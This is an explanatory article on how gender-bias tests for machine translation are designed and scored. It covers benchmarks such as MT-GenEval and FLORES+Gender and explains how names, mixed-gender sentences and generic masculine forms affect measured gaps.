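# Names, multiple people and generic masculine forms in translation tests for gender bias

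## How translation tests measure a gender gap

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of translation systems to handle references to women and men unequally. A system may refer to a woman in the source text as a man. It may make a doctor masculine and a nurse feminine where the source gives neither a gender, or it may translate sentences about women less well overall. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger drew attention to the problem in 2014, after a commercial system translated one of her interviews and repeatedly used masculine pronouns for her. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, reviewed 133 papers on the subject. In February 2025 they also gave Google Translate and DeepL two Finnish sentences, one about a doctor and one about a nurse. The translations used "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse, although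 the Finnish pronoun *hän* can mean either. *ConGA* (2026) reports that two systems translating from English into Italian still produced too many masculine forms and too few feminine ones.

Researchers measure gender bias in a translation system by having it translate sentences about men and sentences about women, scoring both sets and subtracting one score from the other. The result depends on the sentences as well as the system. It can change if a sentence includes a first name that suggests a gender, several people of different genders, or a masculine form that refers to people in general.

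### What a translator must add or drop

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three groups by where they mark gender. Turkish and Finnish are genderless, so apart from a few words such as those for "sister" and "brother", they don't show whether a person is a man or a woman. English has "he" and "she" and some gendered nouns ("mother", "actress"), but its adjectives, articles and verbs stay the same for everyone. Spanish marks gender throughout the sentence. "She is a good friend" has one feminine word, while the Spanish *Ella es una buena amiga* has four and the Turkish *O iyi bir arkadaş* has none.

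Like Turkish, Basque has no grammatical gender, and even its personal pronouns are neutral. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) point out in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* that a Basque text can still show that someone is a woman, through words like *izeba* ("aunt") and names commonly given to girls, such as Ane.

A translator from Basque into Spanish therefore has to add gender, often without any indication of it in the source. A translator from Spanish into Basque drops it, usually without anyone noticing. When translating from English into Spanish, sometimes a pronoun supplies the gender and the translator only has to carry it over to the nouns and adjectives. At other times the English doesn't indicate gender. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "I've never been there", which in Italian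 ends in *stata* if the speaker is a woman and *stato* if he is a man. An ambiguous entity is someone like this speaker, whose gender the source leaves open but the target language normally marks.

Whatever the languages, the comparison takes the same form:

G = Q(masculine) − Q(feminine)

Q is a score where higher is better. G is the gender gap, which is positive when the system did better on the masculine sentences. G is an accuracy gap if Q measures how often the system gives people the right grammatical gender, and a quality gap if Q rates the translation as a whole. The two gaps can differ a great deal for the same translations.

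### Accuracy and coverage

To count gender errors automatically, a program needs the wrong forms as well as the correct ones. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) provides both in a test called MuST-SHE, which contains roughly 1,000 sentences from TED talks for each language pair. Each sentence comes with a correct human translation and a contrastive reference, a copy in which a linguist has switched the gender of the gendered words. When a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the correct Italian is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai*, and the contrastive reference is *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. The program then searches the translation system's output for those four gendered words.

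A translation may contain neither the right nor the wrong form of an annotated gendered word, for example because the system chose a different verb for "brought up" or mangled the sentence. *Test Suites Task* (2023) therefore first measures coverage, the share of annotated gendered words that the system produced in either form. It then measures accuracy, the share of covered words that have the right form. If a test has 100 gendered words and a system produces 60 of them, 45 in the right gender, coverage is 60% and accuracy is 75%. An accuracy below 50% means that the system picked the wrong gender more often than the right one.

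In 2020, Bentivogli and colleagues had instead reported right and wrong forms as shares of all the gendered words. Adding the two shares gives approximate coverage, and dividing the share of right forms by that sum gives accuracy in the later sense. The table shows this calculation for one of their English-to-Italian systems, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a text translator translates it. The system is long obsolete and serves here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

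| | Feminine words | Masculine words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right form, % of all gendered words | 33.7 | 47.6 | 13.9 |
| Wrong form, % of all gendered words | 24.5 | 11.2 | −13.3 |
| Coverage, % | 58.2 | 58.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy on covered words, % | 57.9 | 81.0 | 23.1 |

Papers have called both the first row and the last "accuracy", but one gives a gap of 14 points and the other 23. Coverage is almost the same for the two genders here, which is reassuring. If the program had been able to check 40% of the feminine words and 60% of the masculine ones, the two accuracies would be based on different selections of words, and one selection might be easier.

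Words outside coverage can also carry gender, such as a gendered synonym that the reference does not contain. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) describes a manual check of such cases in English-to-Italian translation. Accuracy shifted a little, but the main findings did not change. This is decent evidence for the method, although it comes from one language pair.

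A system can have low accuracy without ignoring any gender cue in the source. When women in MuST-SHE talked about themselves, the same 2020 system produced 15.9% of the gendered words in the feminine and 34.5% in the masculine, an accuracy of about 32%. Its translation component worked from a written transcript, where "I was born" contains no gender cue. The low accuracy mostly reflects a masculine default, which is the tendency to choose masculine forms when the source gives no gender.

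*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a program to find the word in the output that corresponds to, for example, "doctor" and identify its gender from its article or ending, so it needs no human translation. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) counts a translation as wrong if it contains any word that occurs only in the contrastive reference. A translation that avoids gendered words therefore passes, whereas the coverage rule excludes it from the count.

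### Scores for the whole translation

Three automatic scores are common in this field, and all of them compare the output with a human reference translation. BLEU counts how many of the output's words, and sequences of up to four words, also occur in the reference, and it penalises output that is too short. chrF++ mainly compares short sequences of characters, but also includes single words and word pairs, so a word with one wrong ending still counts as a partial match. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, notes that the character-based score agrees very well with human rankings of translations, especially in languages where words take many forms. Basque is one of those languages. Snover, Dorr and colleagues, in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, describe TER, or translation edit rate, as a measure of how much editing a person would have to do to make the output match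 the reference exactly. A lower TER is better, so its sign must be reversed in the formula for G.

None of these scores gives gendered words extra weight. In MuST-SHE, about 2,000 of 30,000 words are gendered, fewer than two per sentence, so they have little effect on the score. When Bentivogli and colleagues gave their English-to-French system a label with the speaker's gender, the share of gendered words it got right rose from 49.6% to 57.2%, but its BLEU score stayed at 32.2.

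There are two reasons to measure the gap in translation quality between masculine and feminine sentences. First, some translations have no gender to check. When a system translates *la investigadora* ("the female researcher") into Basque, there is no gendered ending to get wrong, so a test can only compare the overall quality of the translation with that of the masculine *el investigador*. Second, a system might translate sentences about women worse in ways unrelated to grammatical gender, such as by garbling a verb or leaving out a clause. Currey and colleagues measure the gap as the BLEU score on masculine sentences minus the score on feminine ones. In a language like Spanish, however, that difference also includes gender errors, since every wrong ending lowers the BLEU score.

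The Italian system from the table shows how hard a quality gap can be to interpret. Its BLEU score was 25.5 on the masculine sentences and 22.8 on the feminine ones, a gap of 2.7 points. Against the contrastive references, which switch the genders, it scored 22.8 and 21.9. Averaging the two scores for each set roughly removes the effect of the system's choice of gender, because a form that loses credit against one reference gains it against the other. The averages are 24.15 for the masculine sentences and 22.35 for the feminine ones, so 1.8 of the 2.7 points are unrelated to masculine or feminine endings. The two sets contain different sentences from different talks, so the feminine ones may have been harder to translate. The scores cannot show whether that explains the remaining gap or whether the system translated the rest of the sentence worse when it was about a woman.

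### Names, several people and the unmarked masculine

First names might make one set of test sentences harder than another, or just different. In *Después de eso, Kavita Paudwal pasó al frente para cantar los bhajans*, a Spanish test sentence from Murillo and colleagues, a singer steps forward to perform devotional songs. Her name is the only gender cue, so a reader who does not know that Kavita is a woman's name cannot tell the singer's gender. A translation system can also misspell the name or translate part of it.

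Multi-entity sentences mention more than one gendered person or group. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman but leaves the nurse's gender open. A Spanish translation needs a gendered form for each of them, so it can be correct for one person and wrong, or only a guess, for the other.

Whether a masculine form is unmarked depends on its meaning. Another sentence from Murillo and colleagues begins *Los parisinos tienen reputación de egocéntricos* (Parisians have a reputation for being self-centred). Its masculine forms refer to all Parisians, not only men.

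### Confounders and effect modifiers

A feature of the test sentences, such as a name, can affect a measured gender gap in two ways. It is a confounder if it occurs more often in one gender's sentences and also affects the score, because it then creates a gap that has nothing to do with gender or hides a real one. It is an effect modifier if it changes the gap's size or direction. Test designers should remove confounding through better design, because it is an error in the comparison, but they should report effect modification because it is a fact about the system.

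An invented example shows confounding in its pure form. Suppose that a system scores 90 on sentences without names and 80 on sentences with names, whatever the gender of the people in them. Names occur in 20% of the masculine sentences and 60% of the feminine ones. Then:

Masculine: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88

Feminine: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80 = 84

The test shows a gap of 4 points in favour of men, even though the system treats the genders identically. The whole gap comes from names. Sentences with names score 10 points lower, and they are 40 percentage points more common in the feminine set. If they were 40 percentage points more common in the masculine set instead, the same system would appear to favour women by 4 points. This calculation is exact for scores that average over sentences but only approximate for BLEU, which pools its counts over the whole test.

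Measuring the gap separately for sentences with and without names reveals the error. The gap is 90 − 90 = 0 without names and 80 − 80 = 0 with them.

Counterfactual pairs build the same comparison into the test. A writer makes a second version of each source sentence that should differ only in the gender of a person, such as "her family moved" for "his family moved". If the test above started with equally many masculine and feminine sentences, names would then occur in 40% of the masculine versions and 40% of the feminine ones. Both sets would score 86, and the false gap would disappear. Pairing also balances anything else the two versions share, such as length, topic or rare vocabulary, without anyone having to list these features beforehand. This is a large advantage over a test like MuST-SHE, at least for quality gaps.

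Pairing masculine and feminine versions of a sentence does not remove effect modification, nor is it meant to. If the invented system still scored 90 on all sentences without names, but 82 on masculine versions with names and 78 on feminine ones, the gap would be 0 without names and 4 points with them. The difference between those two gaps, 4 points, is the interaction effect. The overall gap depends on how many of the pairs contain names. It is 0.8 points if 20% do and 2.4 points if 60% do, so two research groups could measure the same system correctly and publish figures that differ by a factor of three. If the gap were reversed in sentences without names, the two gaps could cancel out and leave an overall gap of zero.

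A feature can be a confounder and an effect modifier at once. *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* gives an example in which smokers develop heart disease four times as often as non-smokers, but 90% of the smokers follow a certain diet and only 10% of the non-smokers do. Within the diet group, smokers fall ill 1.03 times as often as non-smokers, and outside it 1.86 times as often. Diet inflated the raw ratio, so it is a confounder, and the effect of smoking differs between the two diet groups, so diet is also an effect modifier. Names in an unpaired translation test could easily be both.

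Whether a feature counts as a modifier also depends on the scale, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains for medical studies. Suppose a system scores 80 on the masculine versions of easy sentences and 76 on the feminine versions, but 40 and 38 on those of hard sentences. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, but the feminine score is 5% lower than the masculine score in both cases. G is a difference in points, so on this measure the hard sentences would seem to reduce the bias.

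Some features also make the two versions of a pair differ in more than gender. Switching Kavita Paudwal's gender requires another name, and the system may handle one name better than the other. If a sentence is about two men and only one is switched, the feminine version includes a man and a woman, while the masculine version includes only men. Switching *los parisinos* to *las parisinas* changes the meaning from the people of Paris to the women of Paris. A Basque translator can drop the gender from the first without loss, but needs an extra word for "women" to keep the meaning of the second. That extra word alone may explain a lower score on the feminine version.

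## The case for leaving such sentences out

Leaving out sentences that contain names or people of different genders is the simplest way to stop them from distorting a comparison. Currey and colleagues at Amazon did this in MT-GenEval, which they published in 2022 and which researchers still use. Every sentence in its counterfactual set had to mention at least one person whose gender the English makes clear, mention nobody of a different gender, and contain no first names.

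### Why names and mixed company cause trouble

Currey and colleagues considered the bans on first names and on people of different genders necessary for writing counterfactual versions. The invented sentence "Susan finished her degree" shows the difficulty with names. Changing only the pronoun gives "Susan finished his degree", in which "his" seems to refer to someone other than Susan. Changing the name too gives "David finished his degree", but then the two versions differ in name as well as gender.

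They also worried that models associate first names with a gender, which could bias the evaluation. If a sentence contains both "Susan" and "her", and a system translates it with feminine forms, nobody can tell whether the name or the pronoun determined the choice. In "She finished her degree", the pronouns are the only gender cues.

Sentences that mention both men and women pose another problem. Swapping every gender in "She thanked her husband" produces "He thanked his wife". Both versions contain a man and a woman, so the difference between their scores doesn't compare sentences about men with sentences about women. Swapping only one person's gender turns the couple into a same-sex one, and a system may translate the sentence differently because of that. Sentences with several people of the same gender don't have this problem, and MT-GenEval allows them.

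The test also leaves out people whose gender is unclear from the English. Several translations are valid in these cases, and Currey and colleagues regard the choice between them as a matter of customisation, not accuracy.

### Building the pairs

The sentences come from Wikipedia. A program searched for words on a list of gendered terms and also collected the two sentences before each match, to catch gendered words missing from the list. Annotators then checked the three conditions by hand and wrote a counterpart for each sentence, changing every gendered reference. One original says of a girl that "she was educated and permanently scarred by dour nuns". Its counterpart changes the girl to a boy and the nuns to monks.

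Professional translators translated each original from scratch, then edited that translation to produce the one for its counterpart. Two fresh translations would have differed in word choice and word order, which would have affected the scores. The finished test has 600 segments, or 300 pairs, for each of eight target languages: Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

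The test also excludes sentences that a translator can naturally render without choosing a gender, because every reference translation in it has to mark gender. Currey and colleagues did not impose this requirement on the 2,400 segments they released for developing systems, where about 15% of the Hindi references and 11% of the Italian and Spanish ones mark no gender.

The filters missed some gender cues because they exclude first names but not surnames. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) prints a pair of sentences that begin "Sarandon has appeared in two episodes of The Simpsons" and continue with "once as herself" in the feminine version and "once as himself" in the masculine one. A model trained on a lot of text about Susan Sarandon may well produce feminine forms for both.

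### The word-overlap rule

MT-GenEval's accuracy score relies on the two reference translations being identical apart from gender. In the French versions of the sentence about the nuns, the words *il*, *éduqué*, *traumatisé* and *moines* occur only in the masculine reference. A translation of the feminine sentence fails if it contains any of those four words and passes otherwise. This rule depends on excluding sentences that mention both a man and a woman, because the right form for one could be the wrong form for the other.

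A pair counts as correct only if both translations pass, so a system that always wrote masculine forms would get half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs. A system that chose a gender at random for each sentence would also get half of the sentences right, but only a quarter of the pairs. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measures a model's default gender assumptions separately and finds that instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, weakens the masculine default and improves the use of context.

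Currey and colleagues compared the rule's results with professional translators' judgements on another part of MT-GenEval, the contextual set. They measured agreement with an F-score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. It ranged from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish. They could not make the comparison on the counterfactual set because the human judges disagreed too much with one another, which leaves an awkward gap in the evidence for that set's main accuracy score.

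Later work has found that the scoring can accept bad output and reject correct translations. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, point out that an empty output gets a perfect score, since it contains no wrong words. Copying the English source scores 91% to 100%, depending on the language. A correct French translation can fail for writing *le 17 mars* ("17 March") where the reference has *du 17 mars*, because *le* happens to occur only in the masculine reference.

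Merx and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, which also requires at least one word found only in the correct reference. They tested Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, on the counterfactual set, where it averaged 72.8% across the eight languages by the official rule and 59.2% by the strict one. The 13.6-point gap comes from translations that contained neither a listed wrong form nor a listed right one. Some of these are good translations that use a synonym or avoid gender, and others are bad translations that wrongly pass the official rule. The size of this group is a reason not to treat either figure as the model's true accuracy.

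The synonym problem may be modest, at least in Italian. When *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* added hand-judged words to its automatic counts, accuracy changed by 0.23 to 2.89 points. However, that study used MuST-SHE, which sets aside words it cannot match instead of passing them.

### A quality gap of 9.6 points

Pairs also allow a comparison of overall quality. Currey and colleagues ran three unnamed commercial systems on the counterfactual set. Across all systems and languages, the masculine sentences scored an average of 9.6 BLEU points higher. The gap was largest for Russian, at 12.9 to 15.3 points, and smallest for Arabic, at 0.2 to 0.4. Without Arabic, the average would be 11 points. The Arabic result is odd for a language that marks gender so extensively, and the paper does not explain it.

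These systems date from 2022, so the figures are history. How to interpret them still matters, because a BLEU gap includes gender errors, and a single wrong ending can be expensive. Suppose that a 20-word translation matches its reference except for one wrong ending near the middle. That word spoils 1 of the 20 single words, 2 of the 19 word pairs, 3 of the 18 three-word sequences and 4 of the 17 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares that still match:

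(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

On BLEU's scale of 0 to 100, one wrong ending has lowered a score by 14 points. The same mistake lowers the score less in a poor translation, because many of the word sequences containing it would not have matched the reference translation anyway.

Figures from Savoldi and colleagues show how much endings alone can change a score. They took English sentences that leave a person's gender open, translated each one once with Google Translate, and scored the output against a masculine and a feminine reference. Because the output is the same both times, the difference between the two scores can only come from the words that differ between the references. The table lists these differences beside the gaps from 2022.

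| Target language | Gap between masculine and feminine sentences, three systems, 2022 | Same output scored against both references, Google Translate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 9.0 to 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Spanish | 11.0 to 11.3 | 11.0 |
| German | 12.3 to 13.0 | 10.2 |

The two columns come from different sentences and possibly different systems, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows that gender endings alone could account for gaps as large as those of 2022. Gender accuracy on the same sentences would help separate the effect of gender endings from other losses of quality, but Currey and colleagues reported it for the commercial systems only on the contextual set.

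They did look for other losses by hand. A native German speaker read the sentences with the most extreme gaps in each direction. Most showed real differences in quality in parts of the sentence that had nothing to do with gender and were identical in the English. The differences were larger where the masculine version was better. In one example, from a model the team had trained itself, the English ends with "I wanted my mother back", but the German says that the speaker took care of the mother. The German for the masculine version says that the speaker wanted the father, which is closer to the English.

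This is good evidence that such losses exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because one person read a small sample of sentences chosen for their extreme scores.

Currey and colleagues also trained four models on public data for each of three languages. The BLEU gap almost vanished in these models, ranging from 0.2 points in favour of the feminine sentences to 1.0 in favour of the masculine ones, even though the models got the gender wrong in 9% to 37% of the pairs. Their BLEU scores were only about 7 to 15, low enough for gender errors to make little difference. A small BLEU gap can therefore mean that a system treats the genders alike or that it translates everything badly.

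A retest in 2024 found a much smaller gap than the commercial systems had shown. On 250 of the pairs with clear gender, Google Translate scored 44.9 BLEU on the masculine Italian sentences and 42.9 on the feminine ones. Savoldi and colleagues then had professional translators correct the output. Despite the small gap in BLEU, the feminine sentences took 36% longer to correct (2 hours 58 minutes, compared with 2 hours 11 minutes), and the translators had to change 142 feminine sentences and 83 masculine ones. Across all the sentences in the study, including other datasets and languages, the difference in BLEU was only weakly related to the difference in editing (a correlation of −0.19).

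Newer automatic scores don't necessarily solve the problem. Quality estimation programs rate a translation without a reference, and researchers have used MT-GenEval's pairs to test whether they score the translation with the right gender higher. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, found that most of the 11 programs they tested made more mistakes on feminine sentences, with xCOMET XL making 1.8 times as many. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tested five programs, including two of the same ones, and found that they scored the right translation higher in 94% to 99% of German cases but only 55% to 79% of Hindi ones. A quality gap measured with such a program would include the program's own bias.

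### When the cue is in the previous sentence

Each of the contextual set's 1,100 main sentences mentions a person by profession without indicating their gender, which only becomes clear from one or two preceding sentences. Half of the people are women and half are men, and stereotypically female, stereotypically male and neutral professions appear in equal numbers for each gender. Each main sentence comes with a correct reference translation and a contrastive one.

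Currey and colleagues also tried to keep names out, by dropping main sentences that contained common first names from US and UK census data. Annotators checked that each main sentence mentioned exactly one individual. The preceding sentences did not have to meet either condition. In one of the paper's examples, the context is "Paul intervenes and overpowers him, but he wriggles free", and in the main sentence a car then hits the librarian. To translate "librarian" correctly, a system has to identify the librarian as one of the two men in the context. In another example, the main sentence is about someone called Hasanova. The ending *-ova* is typical of women's surnames in Russian and some neighbouring naming traditions.

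Some sentences also mention groups. One main sentence includes "the doctor and some of the patients". The feminine Spanish reference has *la doctora* but leaves the patients masculine, as *algunos de los pacientes*. Savoldi and colleagues wanted every person of unspecified gender to switch, so they revised such references, changing 40 of 250 items for Italian, 28 for German and 15 for Spanish. Even a carefully filtered test therefore contains some sentences with several people and masculine forms that may refer to a mixed group.

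In 2022, human judges found that the three commercial systems gave the person the right gender in only 51% to 61% of cases, depending on the language, which is little better than guessing. Merx and colleagues retested the set with Gemma-3-27B in 2026, using their strict score. The model clearly uses context, since it scored 47.0% when it saw only the main sentence, 67.5% with the preceding text and 72.9% when an instruction stated the person's gender. Some of the remaining 27% are probably correct translations that lack the expected word, so the strict score likely understates what the model can do.

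### One gendered person, counted by pronoun

Translation into English allows a simpler test. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of test passages in 26 languages. In the part that tests translation into English, each source passage is supposed to contain only one gendered person, so a program can look for "he" or "she" in the output without a reference translation. If a passage were about a man and a woman, both pronouns could be correct, and the search could not show whether the system had given them to the right people.

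The passages cover several known difficulties. Some Spanish passages reveal the gender only at the end, as in *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria*. The English has to begin with "She came right away", before the translator reaches the feminine word for "librarian". Finnish passages have neutral pronouns but include words such as *äiti* ("mother") and *isä* ("father").

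Unlike MT-GenEval, MiTTenS keeps first names. One Spanish passage is about a housekeeper called Mario, and the correct English uses "he". The masculine noun *empleado* also gives the gender, so a correct pronoun does not show whether the system used the name or the noun. This matters less for MiTTenS, which is meant to catch errors that could offend or mislead, than it would for a test meant to explain them.

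The limit to one gendered person is also looser than it sounds. One printed example, a short biography of the fictional theologian Suzanne Abamu, names her parents, Maria and Augustin Abamu, and her partner, Marc Benacerraf. It still works as a test because all the pronouns refer to Suzanne. In practice, the condition seems to be that only one person in the passage has gendered pronouns, which is enough for counting but still allows the passage to mention other people.

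Robinson and colleagues tested seven models in December 2023. Overall accuracy was between 92.7% and 99.1%, and every model did worse on passages that called for "she" than on those that called for "he". Each model scored between 14.3% and 71.4% on its weakest combination of language, gender and passage type. All but one of these worst scores are multiples of one seventh (14.3%), which suggests some of the groups contain as few as seven passages. Groups that small are useful for finding faults but not for precise comparisons, and all the models are now out of date.

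### What the exclusions achieve and what they cost

MT-GenEval is a good but narrow test of whether a system carries over someone's gender when the English states it and no first name or person of another gender complicates the sentence. A wrong form in such a sentence is hard to excuse, and a reader can check what went wrong. A test like this is probably the best choice for comparing two versions of a system or checking whether new training data reduced its errors.

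Currey and colleagues list the exclusion of first names and of groups of people of different genders among the limitations. They also note that the test covers only two genders and only translation from English into languages with extensive grammatical gender, and that the annotators made mistakes. One annotator changed "nurse" to "male nurse" when writing a masculine version, although "nurse" needed no change.

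Leaving out names removes the confounding they can cause, but its most serious drawback is that the test can't detect effect modification, meaning whether names change the gap. The invented system with a gap of 0 points in sentences without names and 4 points in sentences with them would show a gap of 0 on a test without names. That figure would be correct for the test's sentences but misleading for a newspaper, which usually introduces people by their full names, or for a biography that mentions a woman's husband, father and sons.

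The score therefore does not measure how a system translates the sentence about Kavita Paudwal, a report on a married couple, or a court case between a man and a woman. It also does not cover a Spanish text about *los parisinos*, since MT-GenEval tests only translation from English. Murillo and colleagues kept sentences of all these kinds in their test and labelled them so they could measure the gap with and without each feature.

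## The case for keeping such sentences and labelling them

A test can include sentences with names, people of different genders or unmarked masculines and still be used in place of a narrower test like MT-GenEval, as long as it labels every such sentence. Anyone who distrusts the labelled sentences can drop them and score the rest.

Murillo and colleagues took this approach in FLORES+Gender, a test of translation into Basque that they presented in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. About half of the English sentences contain a name, and 60% of the Spanish ones contain an unmarked masculine. Excluding every labelled sentence would leave between 21% and 50% of the English set, depending on how much the labels overlap, and at most 40% of the Spanish set.

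However, each label divides a small test into smaller parts, and with enough labels, systems and scores, some comparisons will look significant by chance.

### What labels revealed in MuST-SHE

Similar labels existed before FLORES+Gender. Bentivogli and colleagues marked each MuST-SHE sentence with the speaker's gender and a category. The category separates speakers talking about themselves from people whose gender is clear from other words in the sentence. A second linguist assigned the categories independently and almost never disagreed with the first.

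In *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) added two more sets of labels. One gives the part of speech of every gendered word. The other marks agreement chains, groups of words that must all have the same gender, such as *la primera reina musulmana* ("the first Muslim queen"). Two annotators per language worked independently and agreed closely on both sets.

The part-of-speech labels exposed a large difference between nouns and adjectives that a single accuracy figure had hidden. In six speech translation systems, accuracy was between 16% and 37% on feminine nouns and between 89% and 95% on masculine ones, a gap of 52 to 77 points. For descriptive adjectives the gap was only 14 to 28 points. About 70% of the nouns were occupations, so the problem was worst in words like "lawyer" and "professor". The agreement labels showed that a system that got the gender of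 one word wrong usually got it wrong throughout the phrase. All six systems are now obsolete, but a single accuracy figure could hide similar differences in newer ones.

These labels describe gendered words in the translation, so they are no use for a target language that has hardly any. FLORES+Gender labels the source sentence instead.

### How FLORES+Gender works

The sentences come from FLORES+, a general translation test with 1,012 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage and translations of them into about 200 languages. Murillo and colleagues found gendered references to people in 363 of the Spanish sentences and 155 of the English ones. Spanish has more partly because a plural like *los parisinos* has a gender and "Parisians" doesn't. The team wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence, made matching changes to the Basque reference translations, and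 compared the quality of the output for the two versions. (The same paper tests translation out of Basque with a separate set, WinoMTeus.)

This comparison comes from *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023), whose results show why labels might help. The team filled three English templates with descriptions of people and had linguists translate the sentences into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where a language needed them. Meta's translation model NLLB then translated these back into English. Across 26 languages, the masculine versions scored an average of 3.8 points higher in spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces. The gap was 24 points for Arabic, while five languages, including German and Dutch, showed little difference or a slight advantage for feminine versions.

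The 3.8-point gap comes from an old model and is out of date. It is also hard to interpret, because two of the three templates are about groups: "I have friends who are [...] people" and "What do you think about [...] children?" In Spanish, *amigos* can mean male friends or friends in general. Some of the masculine sentences may therefore use the masculine generically, and without a label readers can't tell how much those sentences contributed to the gap.

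FLORES+Gender has a label for this and two more, all assigned by hand. The sentence counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Label | Spanish sentences | English sentences | What changes between the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several gendered people or groups | 24.5% (89) | 29.0% (45) | The gender of the main person only |
| Name | 19.7% (about 71) | 49.7% (77) | The name, plus any gendered words that go with it |
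| Unmarked masculine | 60.0% (about 218) | Does not apply | People in general become women |

### Three different swaps

The difference between the two versions of a sentence depends on its label, as the last column shows. The gap in sentences with names is therefore a slightly different quantity from the gap in sentences with an unmarked masculine.

Some pairs differ almost only in gender. One English sentence begins "Liggins followed in his father's footsteps". A feminine version only needs to change "his" to "her", and because Basque pronouns are gender-neutral, both versions have the same correct Basque translation. Any difference in score must then come from the system. However, the father is a man in both versions, so only the feminine version mixes genders.

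The same thing happens in a Spanish sentence about the driver of a vehicle that rammed a photographer. In the masculine version, both the driver and the photographer are men. Murillo and colleagues changed the gender of the main subject or the person most relevant to the context, presumably the driver here. If a system does worse on the feminine version, the cause could be that the subject is a woman or that the sentence mixes genders. The label doesn't separate these explanations, but adding a version in which both people are women would, because it has a female subject and no mixture.

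For names, the team looked for a counterpart with similar spelling and the same cultural origin, such as Cristian for Cristina, which is about as good as a name swap can be. Famous names are harder to swap. Where the context allowed, the team replaced highly recognisable ones, such as the racing driver Fernando Alonso's, with plausible alternatives. Alonso's name probably appears thousands of times in a system's training data, and the system may handle a less familiar name worse whatever its gender. If the famous people in FLORES+ are mostly men, this difference in familiarity would create a gap in favour of men that has nothing to do with gender.

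The unmarked masculine involves the biggest change, since the feminine version is only about women and its Basque reference may need an extra word for "women". Omitting one word from an otherwise perfect 15-word translation lowers its chrF++ score by several points, so doing this in perhaps one sentence in ten would produce an average gap of half a point. Such an omission is an error, since it drops information from the source, but it is a different error from translating the rest of a sentence worse because it is about women.

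Another asymmetry, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the feminine version of a sentence with an unmarked masculine is always the edited one, because the original FLORES+ sentence was masculine. Other sentences can have originals of either gender. FLORES+ is public, so a model may have been trained on the original sentences, perhaps even with their Basque translations. It would then do better on the masculine versions of the labelled sentences. Recording which version is the original would let researchers check for this effect.

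### Small gaps overall

Murillo and colleagues tested 15 systems. Eight are language models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of Latxa (a version of Llama adapted to Basque), and SalamandraTA, which specialises in translation. Three are open translation models: NLLB, MADLAD-400 and HiTZ MT (a pair of models from the authors' own research centre). The other four are online services: Google Translate and the Basque Batua, Elia and Itzuli. NLLB, MADLAD-400 and Llama 3.1 predate 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

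The scores are chrF++ and TER, and for both, a positive gap means better results on masculine sentences. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the team used approximate randomisation, taken from Riezler and Maxwell's *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (2005). A program goes through the sentence pairs, randomly swapping the masculine and feminine results or leaving them as they are, then recalculates the gap. It repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

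In translation from Spanish, the chrF++ gaps range from −0.49 points for NLLB to 0.43 for Batua. Eleven of the 15 favour masculine sentences, but only Batua's is significant at the 0.05 level. In TER, Batua and Google Translate have significant gaps of 0.97 and 0.85 points. In translation from English, 13 of the 15 chrF++ gaps favour feminine sentences. Of these, only NLLB's (−1.50) and Claude Sonnet 4's (−1.08) are significant. None of the TER gaps from English is significant.

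That makes five significant results out of 60, when chance alone would produce about three. Systems translating into Basque seem to handle masculine and feminine sentences almost equally well on average, at least by these two scores. The gap in MT-GenEval was far larger, at 9.6 BLEU points, but Basque lacks the gendered endings that were the main source of that gap.

The 13 negative gaps from English are not independent evidence, because all the systems translated the same 155 pairs and were scored against the same references. If a few masculine versions happen to be harder, perhaps because of an unusual name, every system's gap will move in the same direction. The TER results don't support the pattern either, since eight favour feminine sentences and seven favour masculine ones.

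A single bad translation can distort TER, because TER divides the number of edits by the length of the reference and has no upper limit. The smaller Llama model has a TER gap of −60.71 points from English but a chrF++ gap of exactly zero. If the 155 references average 17 words, 60.71 points correspond to about 1,600 edits, and one translation that repeated the same text over and over could account for all of them. The TER gap isn't significant, and chrF++ is the more reliable measure here.

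### Gaps with and without each feature

For each label, Murillo and colleagues also calculated the interaction effect (the gap with the feature minus the gap without it). A positive value means the feature shifts the gap in favour of masculine sentences.

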